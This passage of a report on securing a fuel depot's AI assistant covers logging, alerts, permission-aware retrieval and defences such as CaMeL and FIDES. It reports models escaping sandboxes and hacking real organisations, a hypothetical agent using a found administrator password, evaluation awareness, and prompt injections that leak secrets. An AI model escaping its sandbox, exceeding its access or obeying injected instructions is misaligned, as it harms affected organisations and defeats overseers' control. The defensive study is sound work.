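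A model can pose a risk without being malicious. Nadella argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make a mistake or fall under someone else's control. Companies have spent decades learning how to manage employees with such access. They verify each person's identity, limit what they can do, log what they do, and contain the damage when something goes wrong.

He concludes that the controls on a model must sit outside it, and links this to a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. He accepts that models can usefully test one another, but says that having one opaque model watch another creates "nested black boxes". He therefore wants every meaningful action to leave tamper-proof evidence that a person can read, so that nobody has to rely on the model's own account. He also wants an authorised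 person to be able to stop a model at any point during a task.

At the depot, this would mean the surrounding software writes the log and the assistant cannot edit it. Stopping the assistant should be easy, because the trip on Tank 1 works without it.

Microsoft sells both AI models and tools for controlling them, so Nadella's argument suits its business, but the argument does not depend on those products. Models are less like employees than he suggests. The prospect of dismissal or prison deters people, and it is hard to see what would similarly deter a model. A dishonest engineer usually works at one site, while the same model may run at dozens and have the same fault at each. However, a company can test a model thousands of times before giving it any access, which it cannot do with a new employee.

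A site can also avoid creating some of these insiders by using fewer AI agents. ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, and partner agencies in four other countries advise organisations to consider alternatives to AI agents for repetitive tasks, because the alternatives may carry less risk. If the depot wants a list of active bypasses every morning, an ordinary database report is enough.

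### Leaving the sandbox

Suppose the depot's assistant is an agent that can search the file server and run small programs, and a manager asks it to summarise the year's trips on Tank 1. The hazard study would help, but the assistant's account can't open it. An old setup file on the server contains an administrator's password. If the assistant used the password to open the study, it would be misusing its access, even though no attacker had planted an instruction, the manager had asked for nothing improper, and the summary might be very good.

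AI companies test for this kind of behaviour in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, was less inclined than earlier models to leave its sandbox in controlled tests.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakens a sandbox, gives a model an ordinary task inside it, and leaves something useful outside. The test did not involve a plant. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but once outside, they misbehaved far less often than earlier models.

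The researchers also tried simple remedies, such as telling the model what the sandbox is for and what its rules are, or giving it a way to report a gap. In the best result, models reached outside the sandbox 96% less often. A model that had done so in one case in three would then do so in about one in 75. That is a large reduction for a few lines of instructions, and a plant could do the same at almost no cost, though it would still need to restrict access to its hazard studies.

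Models have also escaped their test environments when nobody was testing whether they could. In a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off.

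None of these rates measures how often the depot's own assistant would misbehave. The tests tempt the model to misbehave, which probably makes the rates higher than they would be in routine work. But models may also behave better when they recognise a test. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a figure from a different set of Anthropic's tests, its automated behavioural audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, signals inside the model suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

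The results matter most for agents with broad tools. In GE Vernova's plant assistant, fixed code decides what to look up, so the model has few ways to go beyond its task.

### Logs with names in them

A log helps only if it shows who asked each question. If everyone on shift uses one control-room login, the depot can learn that somebody asked about every tank on Tuesday night but not who. Each person therefore needs their own login for the assistant, even if they share a screen.

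The log should also record what the software fetched, because a harmless-sounding question such as "Is Tank 1 all right?" might retrieve a passage from the hazard study.

The software can check the assistant's own conduct by confirming that every record it fetches traces back to a question from a named person or to a scheduled job. If the assistant fetches a record with neither, or through an account that isn't its own, something is wrong. This check should produce few false alarms, since an assistant has no reason to look up records its tasks don't require.

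People sometimes have good reasons to ask unusual questions, which makes alerts about them less reliable. An alert on unusual breadth might count how many pieces of equipment and how many kinds of fact a person asks about in a week, then compare the totals with those of others in the same job. Because of aggregation risk, the mix of questions matters more than the number. Forty questions about one valve usually mean a difficult repair, whereas 18 questions covering the trip point, bypass and margin for each of six tanks come close to a full map.

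Honest work can look like that. A new engineer learning the site will ask about everything, and so will a HAZOP team. After an unexplained trip, the engineer on duty may have to search widely and fast, so the alert should go to a reviewer without cutting off the answers. The software should keep totals over months as well as weeks, because trip points stay valid for years and someone could collect them slowly.

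### How many alerts would be false

Suppose the company that owns the depot has 500 people using its assistants. The breadth alert goes off in 1% of the weeks a person spends on honest work and in 80% of the weeks a person spends collecting material for an attack. One person collects such material for two weeks during the year.

The honest staff work about 26,000 person-weeks a year and set off about 260 false alerts, or five a week. The malicious staff member sets off 1.6 on average, so only about one alert in 160 is real. A stricter alert might go off in 0.1% of honest person-weeks but only 40% of malicious ones.

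| | Looser alert | Stricter alert |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts in a year | 260 | 26 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 160 | 1 in 34 |
| Chance of at least one real alert in the two weeks | 96% | 64% |

The last row assumes that the two weeks are independent. The rates are invented, but any similar set would give a similar result, because malicious insiders are rare. The looser alert's apparent advantage depends on the reviewer still paying attention by the hundredth false alarm. A company that can spare someone for only an hour a week might do better with the stricter alert.

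Anthropic's search of its own records shows the problem at a much larger scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The company searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

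An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident. That search covered the tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and the company had wrongly left out the set containing this incident. A plant could make the same mistake by collecting logs from the control room's assistant but forgetting those from the copy that the maintenance contractor uses.

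### Decoys and second readers

A decoy record is a false document that nobody needs for their work, so anyone who opens it attracts attention. In the 1980s, Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at a Californian laboratory, filled a directory with invented defence files. An intruder spent so long reading them that investigators could trace the connection.

Decoys work better on a file server than in a plant assistant. If the depot planted a false trip point for Tank 1, the assistant might retrieve it and give it to an operator who needed the true one. A safer decoy would describe equipment that does not exist, such as a Tank 9 at a depot with six tanks. The software would log any attempt to fetch it but keep it out of every answer. A similarity search might still fetch it for an innocent question about tanks, so the alert should count only requests that name Tank 9.

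The depot could also require a colleague to approve each request for the few records that would do the most damage on their own, such as a HAZOP report, before the assistant answers. Waiting for approval is too slow for a night shift with a real problem, so the depot might let the shift supervisor open the report at once and have someone review the request the next morning. For everything else, a second person can read the alerts afterwards. That person should not be the assistant's administrator, because an administrator could then ask whatever they liked and clear their own alerts.

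### The log becomes sensitive too

A log detailed enough to catch an insider is also worth stealing because, like any other saved conversation, it collects pieces of the map. It also shows what staff are worried about. For example, ten questions about the same sensor in a month suggest a fault that may not yet be in any maintenance record.

The depot could reduce this risk by logging references to passages instead of their text. An entry might record that an engineer's question led the software to fetch passage 12 of version 3 of a hazard study, without copying the passage. A reviewer with the right permission could look it up. The depot could keep the references for years, because slow collection takes that long to notice, and delete the full text of questions and answers after a few months. It would also need to record who reads the log, since the log is another way to reach the map.

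Monitoring can also make the depot less safe, because an operator who thinks every question counts against them may decide not to ask whether the trip on Tank 1 is back in service. The depot should tell staff what sets off an alert and who reads it, and make clear that nobody will get into trouble for asking about a bypass.

### Ten practices for agent incidents

In October 2026, the US government bodies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published advice on what to do when an AI agent goes beyond its task. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the term the US government now prefers for AI. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) connects the advice to a summer in which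 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The examples in the last column are adaptations for the depot and do not come from the agencies.

| Stage | Practice | At the depot |
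|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give the assistant only the access its tasks require |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Rehearse a night on which the assistant opens a hazard study nobody asked for |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Alert on any record fetched without a question |
| Detect | 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Set off a test alert and see whether anyone responds |
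| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence | Save the log before restarting anything |
| Respond | 6. Shutting down undesired activity | Stop the assistant and go back to the documents |
| Recover | 7. Stronger containment before restarting | Find the password it used, change it and look for others |
| Report | 8. Coordination with those affected | Call the pipeline company if its contract was in the answer |
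| Report | 9. Notifying government | Know in advance which agency to call |
| Report | 10. Sharing information publicly | Describe the failure without the depot's details |

Under the first practice, the agencies want designers to expect that agents will often find and exploit badly configured systems, so designers should plan for the forgotten password in the setup file as the normal case. The agencies also say AI systems may attack a site's controls as a test only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. The depot should run such a test on a copy of its records, well away from the plant network.

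The document defines an "SI control incident" as one involving significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. The agencies count a prompt injection as an instruction, so the definition excludes actions caused by one. If the assistant sends out a hazard study because of a hidden line in the contractor's report, that is an ordinary cybersecurity incident, but if it does so unprompted, it is a control incident. The depot will not know at first which has happened, so it needs one plan that covers both. The agencies give unauthorised movement of physical machinery as an example of a control incident. They separately define near-misses as events that could foreseeably have led to an incident but did not, which plants already record for their equipment.

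Johnson reports that the guidance warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, had told Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read. A plant assistant produces far less data, and a person could probably keep up with the alerts from one depot.

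In a press release, the NSA (2026) lists the movement of sensitive data to unauthorised systems among the harms and urges every organisation that uses such AI to adopt the practices. Responsibilities are less clear when a plant buys its assistant from one company, which rents the model from another. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the subjects for future work. Until that work is done, the depot's contract with its supplier would have to state who keeps the logs, who may stop the assistant and who calls whom.

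## Limiting what the assistant holds and what each user can retrieve

The surest way to keep the depot's assistant from leaking a record, such as a hazard study, is to never give it the record, but then the assistant can't use it to help the safety engineer. For the records it does share with the assistant, the depot has to decide who may retrieve what and find software that enforces those decisions. Researchers have tried several designs, and some work far better than others.

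### Deciding which records to admit

One way to sort the records is to ask what an outsider would learn from each and how long it would stay true. At the depot, the result might look like this:

| Records | Value to an outsider | Where they could go |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' manuals, general guidance on petrol tanks | Low, since much of it is public | Any assistant, including one that a supplier hosts |
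| Delivery schedule, bypass records | Lasts hours or days | An assistant on the depot's own computers |
| Trip points, control logic and the graph built from it | Lasts for years | The same assistant, in a separate store for named jobs |
| HAZOP reports, notes on unrepaired faults | Lasts for years and points to weaknesses | No assistant |

A safety engineer might well object to the last row, because engineers would naturally look up a HAZOP report after an unexplained trip. The depot could compromise by letting the assistant hold a study's conclusion but not the study itself. An operator needs the rule against filling Tank 1 during a bypass much more than the reasoning behind it. Anything software makes from a record, such as a summary or a set of graph links, should stay in the same row as the original.

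Training data needs the same sorting. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners ask operators to find out where the plant data used to train a model is stored, keep it under their own control, and manage who can view or change it.

US regulators have already made some of these choices for nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2008 rule on safeguards information covered a plant's detailed security measures and the location of certain equipment vital to safety. Readers needed a background check and a reason to know. Plants could process the information only on stand-alone computers, not connected to any network that unauthorised people could use. Under the rule, an assistant open to the whole site could not have held these records, even on the plant's own server.

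The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's standards for the bulk power system, in force since 2024, are looser. Utilities must authorise each person's access to sensitive information about the grid's control systems according to need, and review those authorisations at least every 15 months. A person counts as having access only if they can obtain the information and use it, so a utility can store encrypted records with an outside company that has no key. That helps little with a hosted assistant, because a language model normally needs readable text.

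### Where the model runs

The December 2025 guidance advises against sharing sensitive data with AI models, but it also discusses local hosting and contracts for cloud systems. It is therefore probably more useful as a ranking of options than as a strict ban, which would rule out any assistant that knows a trip point. A site should share as little sensitive data as it can, and share the least with models outside its control.

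If the model runs on the depot's own server, the depot decides who can reach it and what happens to the logs. The depot also has to buy the hardware, install updates and find someone to maintain the system, which is hard for a small depot. It can only use models whose makers allow local use.

A supplier that hosts the model takes over most of that work, but its staff and subcontractors may be able to access whatever the assistant processes. CISA and its partners point out that a company based abroad may have to obey directions from its own government that go against its customer's interests. They suggest a contract that states where the data is stored, how it is sent and encrypted, and whether the supplier may train on it. They also suggest that operators ask whether the product can run on site, or at least without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud.

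As a compromise, the depot might keep its records on its own premises and rent only the model. The supplier would still receive the passages retrieved for each question, and over a few years those could cover most of the important information in the records.

A supplier may also depend on other companies. Under the same guidance, operators should require suppliers to explain where the AI models in their products come from and where they run.

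An operator can acquire AI without choosing an assistant. The guidance notes that some OT devices now have AI built in, which may need an internet connection to work. If the depot ordered a replacement tank gauge with built-in AI, that connection could give the depot's data a new route off the site. The guidance therefore recommends that suppliers disclose such features and that operators control when they are on.

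### Older rules about who may read what

Least privilege is harder to apply to an assistant than to a person. The assistant's task is to answer everyone's questions, so even an account limited to that task can read everything, and each user gains that access by asking. Hardy's compiler had the same fault. The usual remedy is for the retrieval software to search with the user's permissions instead of the assistant's. This requires identifying each user, which is another reason not to share one control-room login.

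In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the research organisation MITRE described rules for military computers that held secrets at several levels. The first rule stops users from reading anything above their own level. The second stops a program working at a high level from writing to a lower one, where people without clearance could read the result.

An assistant can easily break the second rule. Suppose the safety engineer asks it to draft a monthly report, and the draft includes a line from a hazard study. If the depot files the report where everyone can read it, the line has moved down a level, even though every permission check on the study worked. The depot could give each report the highest label among its sources, and information-flow tracking can carry those labels over automatically. But labels then tend to rise over time until operators can't open reports they need, and someone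 has to review and lower them.

In 1989 David Brewer and Michael Nash wrote a rule for consultants who advise competing companies. An analyst may start with any bank's files, but after reading them cannot open those of the bank's competitors. Access therefore depends on what the user has already seen, so the rule cannot be written as a fixed list of permissions.

### Telling the model to refuse

The easiest design to build puts the access rules in the model's instructions and relies on the model to refuse. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues tested this in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), using two public collections of questions about databases. They gave each of the 233 databases four roles, from one that could read everything to one that could read only a few harmless tables, and used fixed code to determine which questions each role could ask. The model had to write a database query for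 each allowed question and refuse the rest.

The researchers scored refusals using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model lets a forbidden question through or refuses an allowed one. On the simpler collection, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.80 when it did the whole job itself and 0.88 when one copy wrote the query and another checked it against the rules. On the harder collection, splitting the job this way raised the score from 0.70 to 0.85.

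Further training worked well only on questions similar to the training data. A small model trained on the simpler collection scored 0.93 on new questions of the same kind but 0.66 on the harder collection. Some of the smaller models also wrote "Access Denied" but then supplied the query.

All the designs got worse as the rules got longer. These are the scores on the harder collection for two versions built on GPT models:

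| Average length of the rules | One model answers and decides | A second model checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 characters | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 8,000 characters | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 22,700 characters | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The paper also reports that the version with a checker let through 5.5% of forbidden questions under short rules and 33.0% under long ones. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the same paper's result that this version correctly refused 97.4% of forbidden questions under long rules. One of the columns is probably mislabelled, so the falling overall score is the safer result to rely on. That fall is a problem for a plant, where rules covering hundreds of pieces of equipment and a dozen jobs would soon run to many pages.

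The models in that study are small and old. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test, also on small models, using records from a simulated hospital system. The restricted information was already in the context, as it would be if retrieval ignored permissions. With no rules, two models disclosed something restricted in about 97% of cases. With the rules in their instructions, one still did so in 9.0% of cases and the other in 42.2%. When users tried to talk the better model out of its rules, for instance by claiming to be an administrator, its disclosure rate rose to 14.0%.

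Sun and colleagues did much better by changing the model's internal calculations according to the user's permission level. Their best version leaked in 0.0% of cases on one model and 2.5% on the other, and in 1.0% of the hostile cases. They offer no formal guarantee and describe the method as an addition to ordinary access control. The depot might add it to its own access control for text that some users are allowed to read only in part. Keeping a hazard study out of the model's context is simpler.

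### Filtering before retrieval

To limit what each user can retrieve, the software labels each passage with who may read it and searches only the passages open to the person asking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares this with two alternatives. A site can put restricted records in a separate store, which gives strong protection but leads to duplicate copies and a growing number of stores. Or it can search everything and remove forbidden passages afterwards. Filtering afterwards is the easiest approach to build but the weakest, because if the filter fails, nothing else keeps a forbidden passage from the model.

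A practical drawback of labels is that if the depot decides operators should no longer see the pump interlock, someone has to relabel every passage that mentions it. The main example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines the methods, using labels for most records, a second filter behind them and a separate store for the restricted class. That would suit the depot because few of its records are highly sensitive.

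*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems and concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones. In one study it cites, the common practice of searching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of basic queries. In another, a rule inside the database cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That drop could easily be luck, and even a true rate of 0.3% would produce no leaks in 1,000 queries about one time in 20. The better argument for a database rule is that it is fixed code, so a cleverly worded question cannot change how it works.

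More sophisticated filters have not clearly done better. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes an AI filter that judged what each role should see and scored 0.89 over 389 queries, while a fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. Another filter, meant to catch confidential company projects, found only 74% of the relevant cases when users did not name the project. Operators may also leave out names, for example by asking "Is the big tank all right?"

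*Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a filter that avoids the problem by not using the question at all. A fixed rule permits or denies each document based on the user's role and relationship to it, before the document reaches the model. Hidden text in a contractor's report cannot change that rule, even if it changes what the assistant looks for.

The survey's evidence as a whole deserves some caution, because in 108 of the 118 studies the researchers found that their own defence improved protection. The reviewers had concerns about independence in 109 of the studies, since researchers nearly always tested their defences against attacks they had set up themselves.

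### Checking permission at every link

A knowledge graph can expose documents that a permission filter has correctly excluded. Suppose a technician who works for the depot's contractor may read bypass record 14 but not the hazard study. The search finds the bypass record and skips the study. The software then follows links from the record to collect related facts. The record mentions the high-level sensor, and the sensor's node links to every document that mentions it, including the hazard study. If the software checks permissions only during the first search, it adds the study to the assistant's context.

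Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured how often this happens. He built a graph of 2,785 nodes and 15,514 links from 1,000 invented documents belonging to four organisations that shared one system. He asked 500 questions as a user who belonged to one of the organisations and had clearance for ordinary internal documents. For comparison, he used 50,000 Enron emails, divided by department, and sections of annual reports from 20 companies, divided by industry.

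With similarity search alone and a filter on whose documents the user could see, nothing leaked. When the software went on to follow links without checking again, the results for ordinary questions were these:

| Documents | Questions that brought in unauthorised items | Average unauthorised items per question |
|---|---|---|
| Four invented organisations | 95.4% | 16.0 |
| Enron emails | 69.5% | 7.1 |
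| Annual reports | 8.5% | 0.4 |

This did not require an attack. The organisations shared suppliers, staff and standards, and each shared name formed a bridge between their documents. When Thornton removed the bridges he had added on purpose, 93% of questions in a hostile set still caused leaks, because the software had also turned dates, sums of money and other incidental terms into nodes. A better search model made the leakage slightly worse, because it found more relevant passages and so had more starting points.

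Every leak happened exactly two links from the starting passage, as in the sensor example, because passages connect through the things they mention and the shortest route between two passages therefore has two links. A search limited to one link leaked nothing, and neither did one limited to 25 nodes. GE Vernova's assistant exceeds both limits, following up to ten links and collecting up to 150 nodes, but its graph records control logic rather than mentions in documents and may behave differently.

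The remedy was to check the owner and sensitivity of every item that the software reached through the graph. This check removed all measured leakage from all three collections and added less than a millisecond per question. It also withstood seven kinds of attack, including some that used forged labels.

Despite its name, the "per-hop authorization" check ran only after the software had followed the links without restriction, just before it passed on what it had collected. This is filtering after retrieval, the practice that did badly in the survey. Thornton counted only what ended up in the context, so a forbidden passage that the software fetched and then dropped did not count as a leak. A plant would do better to have the software stop at each forbidden node, which Thornton also recommends for efficiency, so that no forbidden passage leaves the store.

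The check also discarded every shared node, because these nodes belonged to no single organisation and had a blank owner label. The number of permitted items per question fell from 94 to 56. At the depot, a similar rule could discard the node for the sensor itself, and an operator might get the documents without the link that explains them. Thornton proposes a finer rule, which he has not tested. It would let the software pass through a shared node if the user's organisation mentions it, but the software would have to check the passage at the other end.

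He also tested wrong labels. With up to 5% of the sensitivity labels changed at random, leakage stayed at zero. But most of the protection came from labels recording which organisation owned each item, and he left those unchanged. The depot is a single organisation, so it would depend on sensitivity labels, which hardly mattered in his test. If its hazard studies made up 400 passages and 2% were labelled too low, eight passages would be open to people who should not see them, and no check based on the labels would detect the error. The survey by Liu and colleagues, citing work by Thornton, concludes that such defences remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels are wrong. The difference between these findings may well depend on which labels are wrong.

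Someone therefore has to audit the labels, starting with those on the hazard studies. The system should assign each label when a record comes in, because if uploaders can choose the label, a careless contractor can open a file to everyone.

### Conversations with several people

All these checks limit what one user may see, but an answer often reaches other people too. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps an employee reply to an email and can search everything the employee can read. Hidden text in the incoming email leads the assistant to take a confidential figure from a document the employee is allowed to open and put it in the draft in disguised form. The employee approves the draft because it looks harmless, and the outsider who wrote the email gets the figure.

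A paper from Microsoft proposes that an AI assistant should use only material that every participant may see. If an engineer may read documents A, B and C and a contractor may read B, C and D, the assistant may draw only on B and C when it helps the engineer reply to the contractor. To use anything else, it needs the engineer's explicit consent, and when it sends messages by itself, it must leave that material out. The same rule covers anyone copied in and everyone who can read a shared document.

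This keeps the trip point out of the note to the contractor about Tuesday's repair. The engineer who asks for the draft can see the trip point, but the contractor's permissions apply too, so it never enters the context. A message to the whole shift would likewise use only what the newest operator can see.

Bhatt and colleagues extend the rule to training. A model trained on private documents should be open only to people who may read all of them. If the depot trained a model on all its records, perhaps only the safety engineer could use it. A model for everybody could learn only from documents that everybody may read. Between these extremes, a company has to choose a group of people and a set of documents that they may all read. Finding the largest such pairing is computationally hard, so the researchers try the company's existing access lists and pick the best. Microsoft offers a version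 of this in Copilot Tuning, a product that trains models on a customer's own data.

This position paper reports no leakage rates, so its case rests on logic. If the permissions are right and the software obeys them, participants cannot receive documents they are not entitled to. The researchers accept that access lists can be wrong or out of date. The rule also makes group conversations less useful as they grow, and engineers who find the assistant unhelpful in a meeting may paste in the withheld passage themselves.

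### Two questions at the depot

Suppose the depot has given the assistant the study behind Tank 1's safety margin after all, but lets only the safety engineer read it. Operators may read the delivery schedule, bypass records and trip points. The contractor's technician may read the sensor manual, the test procedure and bypass record 14.

An operator asks whether Tuesday's two o'clock delivery can start. The software takes the operator's identity from the login and searches only the records open to operators. It finds the schedule and bypass record 14, follows the links from Tank 1 and checks each item it reaches. The model receives the two records and answers that filling has to wait until four.

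The technician then asks how many minutes Tank 1 has between the trip and an overflow. The search finds the manual and the bypass record, neither of which contains the figure, and the model replies that no record open to the technician answers the question. It also gives the safety engineer's number. The four designs would treat these questions differently:

| Design | The operator's question | The technician's question |
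|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to refuse | The model may also receive the study, and should ignore it | The model receives the study and has to withhold it |
| Filtering before retrieval | The search covers only operators' records | The search never reaches the study |
| Checking every link | The software may follow links to the sensor and the bypass | The software stops at the study, or drops it |
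| Only what all participants may see | Unchanged if the operator is alone | Still refused if the safety engineer joins the conversation |

The wording of a refusal can reveal restricted information. If the assistant answers "You may not see the fault report on this sensor", the technician learns that there is one. The assistant can avoid this by giving the same reply whether a record is missing or forbidden, though this causes some confusion for honest users.

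Filters can also make an answer dangerous by hiding a record it depends on. Suppose the delivery scheduler may read the schedule but not the bypass records, and asks the operator's question. The search returns a delivery at two o'clock and no reason to stop it, so the model's answer may well be yes, which is the mistake the bypass record exists to prevent. A rule-checking program with access to every bypass record would avoid this. Where a missing record could make an answer unsafe, the depot should let more users see the conclusion than can read the record itself.

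### When two permitted answers combine

The technician can still work out the forbidden figure. According to the test procedure, the trip should act ten minutes after the alarm at the full filling rate. According to the depot's emergency plan, which every contractor has to read, petrol would overflow 15 minutes after the alarm if nothing stopped the flow. The technician asks the assistant for both times, which it is allowed to give, and subtracts one from the other to get the safety margin of five minutes.

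This is a small case of aggregation risk. No check failed, and no label on either document could have prevented it, because neither document contains the figure. If a single question brings both passages into the model's context, the model can do the subtraction itself.

Research on defences has concentrated on attacks that target single questions. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135 studies by the attacker's aim. In 31 of the 64 studies of attacks, the attacker had an aim that spanned many questions, such as recovering as much of a data store as possible. Only two of the 56 studies of defences addressed aims of that kind.

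A series of questions can reveal much of the information an assistant is meant to protect. In their own experiment, Liu and colleagues added a filter that stopped a model from copying passages of 20 tokens or more from protected documents. The filter blocked every such passage, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adjusting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

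A possible defence is to apply the Brewer-Nash rule. The depot would list pairs of facts that together reveal a third, and the software would record which of them each account had received. Once the technician had seen the timing in the emergency plan, the assistant would withhold the timing in the test procedure. Because Tank 1's dimensions stay the same for years, the software would have to keep these records for as long.

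This works only for combinations that someone has thought to list, and the list would be a guide to the depot's secrets. Two technicians could ask one question each and share the answers. The software also has no record of what people have read on paper, and every contractor has read the emergency plan. The depot would do better to accept that contractors can work out the margin, or to take the timing out of the plan if an instruction to leave at the alarm would work as well.

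The order in which people ask questions also matters. A technician who asked about the emergency plan in March could find the test procedure blocked in June, halfway through a repair. That is the intended result for two banks' files, but for a safety system the depot has to decide beforehand which fact in each pair people need to work safely, keep that fact available to them whatever they have already seen, and restrict the other.

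## Keeping untrusted text, sensitive knowledge and outward channels apart

Permission checks keep the contractor's technician from reading the study behind Tank 1's safety margin but let the safety engineer read it. If the engineer's question brings the study and a contractor's report into the same context, a hidden instruction in the report can lead the assistant to misuse the engineer's permissions. Some designers assume that a model will sometimes follow such instructions, so they use ordinary code around the model to keep it from reaching either the secrets or a channel for sending them out.

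### Planning before reading

In 2023 Willison suggested splitting an assistant into two models, one that plans and one that reads. Google DeepMind turned the idea into a working system called CaMeL in 2025, which Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe in detail. If the safety engineer asked such a system to summarise the contractor's latest report on Tank 1 and send the summary to the shift supervisor, it would go through four steps:

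1. A planning model receives the request and a description of the tools, but none of the depot's documents. It writes a short program that fetches the report, has it summarised and sends the summary to the supervisor.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the report and stores it without passing the text to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the report and returns a summary.
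4. The interpreter tags the report and the summary with where they came from and who may read them. Before each tool call, it checks these tags against the depot's rules.

The hidden line reaches only the second model. It can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that fetches the hazard study, because the program was complete before any model read the report.

The tags guard against a different attack. If the engineer had asked the assistant to send the summary to the address given in the report, an intruder could have changed that address without changing the program. A rule that addresses must come from a trusted source would block the message. An ordinary sandbox might not, because *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that allows email also allows a plausible email with secrets in it.

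Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office tasks, such as handling email and paying bills, with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the attacks and still completed a comparable share of the tasks.

In later tests, CaMeL's drawbacks look larger. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran the 97 tasks without attacks, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than lighter defences, because the programs it writes are longer than ordinary tool requests. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a retest with newer models, few attacks succeeded but the agents also completed fewer tasks.

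Most of the lost tasks are lost because the planning model has to plan every step in advance, which is hard when the right next step depends on the result of the last one. Tracing the cause of a trip is an example. An engineer who finds the valve's signal normal checks the power supply next, but a program written beforehand can do so only if the planning model included that check.

CaMeL's interpreter checks each tool call as it comes up, so a bad plan may run for some time before a rule stops it. The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, also called CaMeLoT, checks the plan before it runs. It converts the plan into a set of states and tests every path through them against rules about the order of steps. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and can repair the plan. The depot could require every plan that answers a question about starting a delivery to fetch the current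 bypass records first. This would rule out answers based on the delivery schedule alone, though the model could still misread a bypass record.

CaMeLoT could check 22 of the 28 CaMeL rules that the team tried to reproduce. Others depended on facts known only when the plan runs, such as who can open a shared file.

CaMeL's guarantee also depends on complete tags, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that the tags are sometimes incomplete. Suppose a program starts with the note "no fault reported" and changes it only if the contractor's report mentions a fault. If the report mentions none, the change never runs, so the note keeps its trusted tag even though its content depended on the untrusted report.

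### Labelling data and blocking forbidden flows

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to every piece of data. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the assistant combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both may read it. For example, a hazard study may be readable only by the safety engineer, while the engineer, the operators and the contractor may all read an untrusted service report. A text that draws on both is untrusted, and only the engineer may read it.

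Fixed code checks these labels before each tool call, using two basic rules. An action with consequences can go ahead only if no untrusted text influenced it. A message can go out only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it.

A site can require a message to satisfy both rules or just one. In Microsoft's later tests, one was enough, so an agent that had read nothing untrusted could send a confidential file to anyone, on the assumption that the user intended it. A plant would want to require both for messages containing its hazard studies, because engineers can be careless or malicious.

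Labels alone would make an assistant nearly useless, because once a contractor's report entered the context, everything the model did afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore puts untrusted text in a named variable. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, have a second model answer a question about it, or read the text itself and work under the restrictions that follow. The planning model also chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, so it can change its plan in a way that CaMeL cannot.

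Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The attack counts below exclude cases the benchmark scored incorrectly. The completion rates are averages across AgentDojo's four office environments, measured without attacks.

| Version | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
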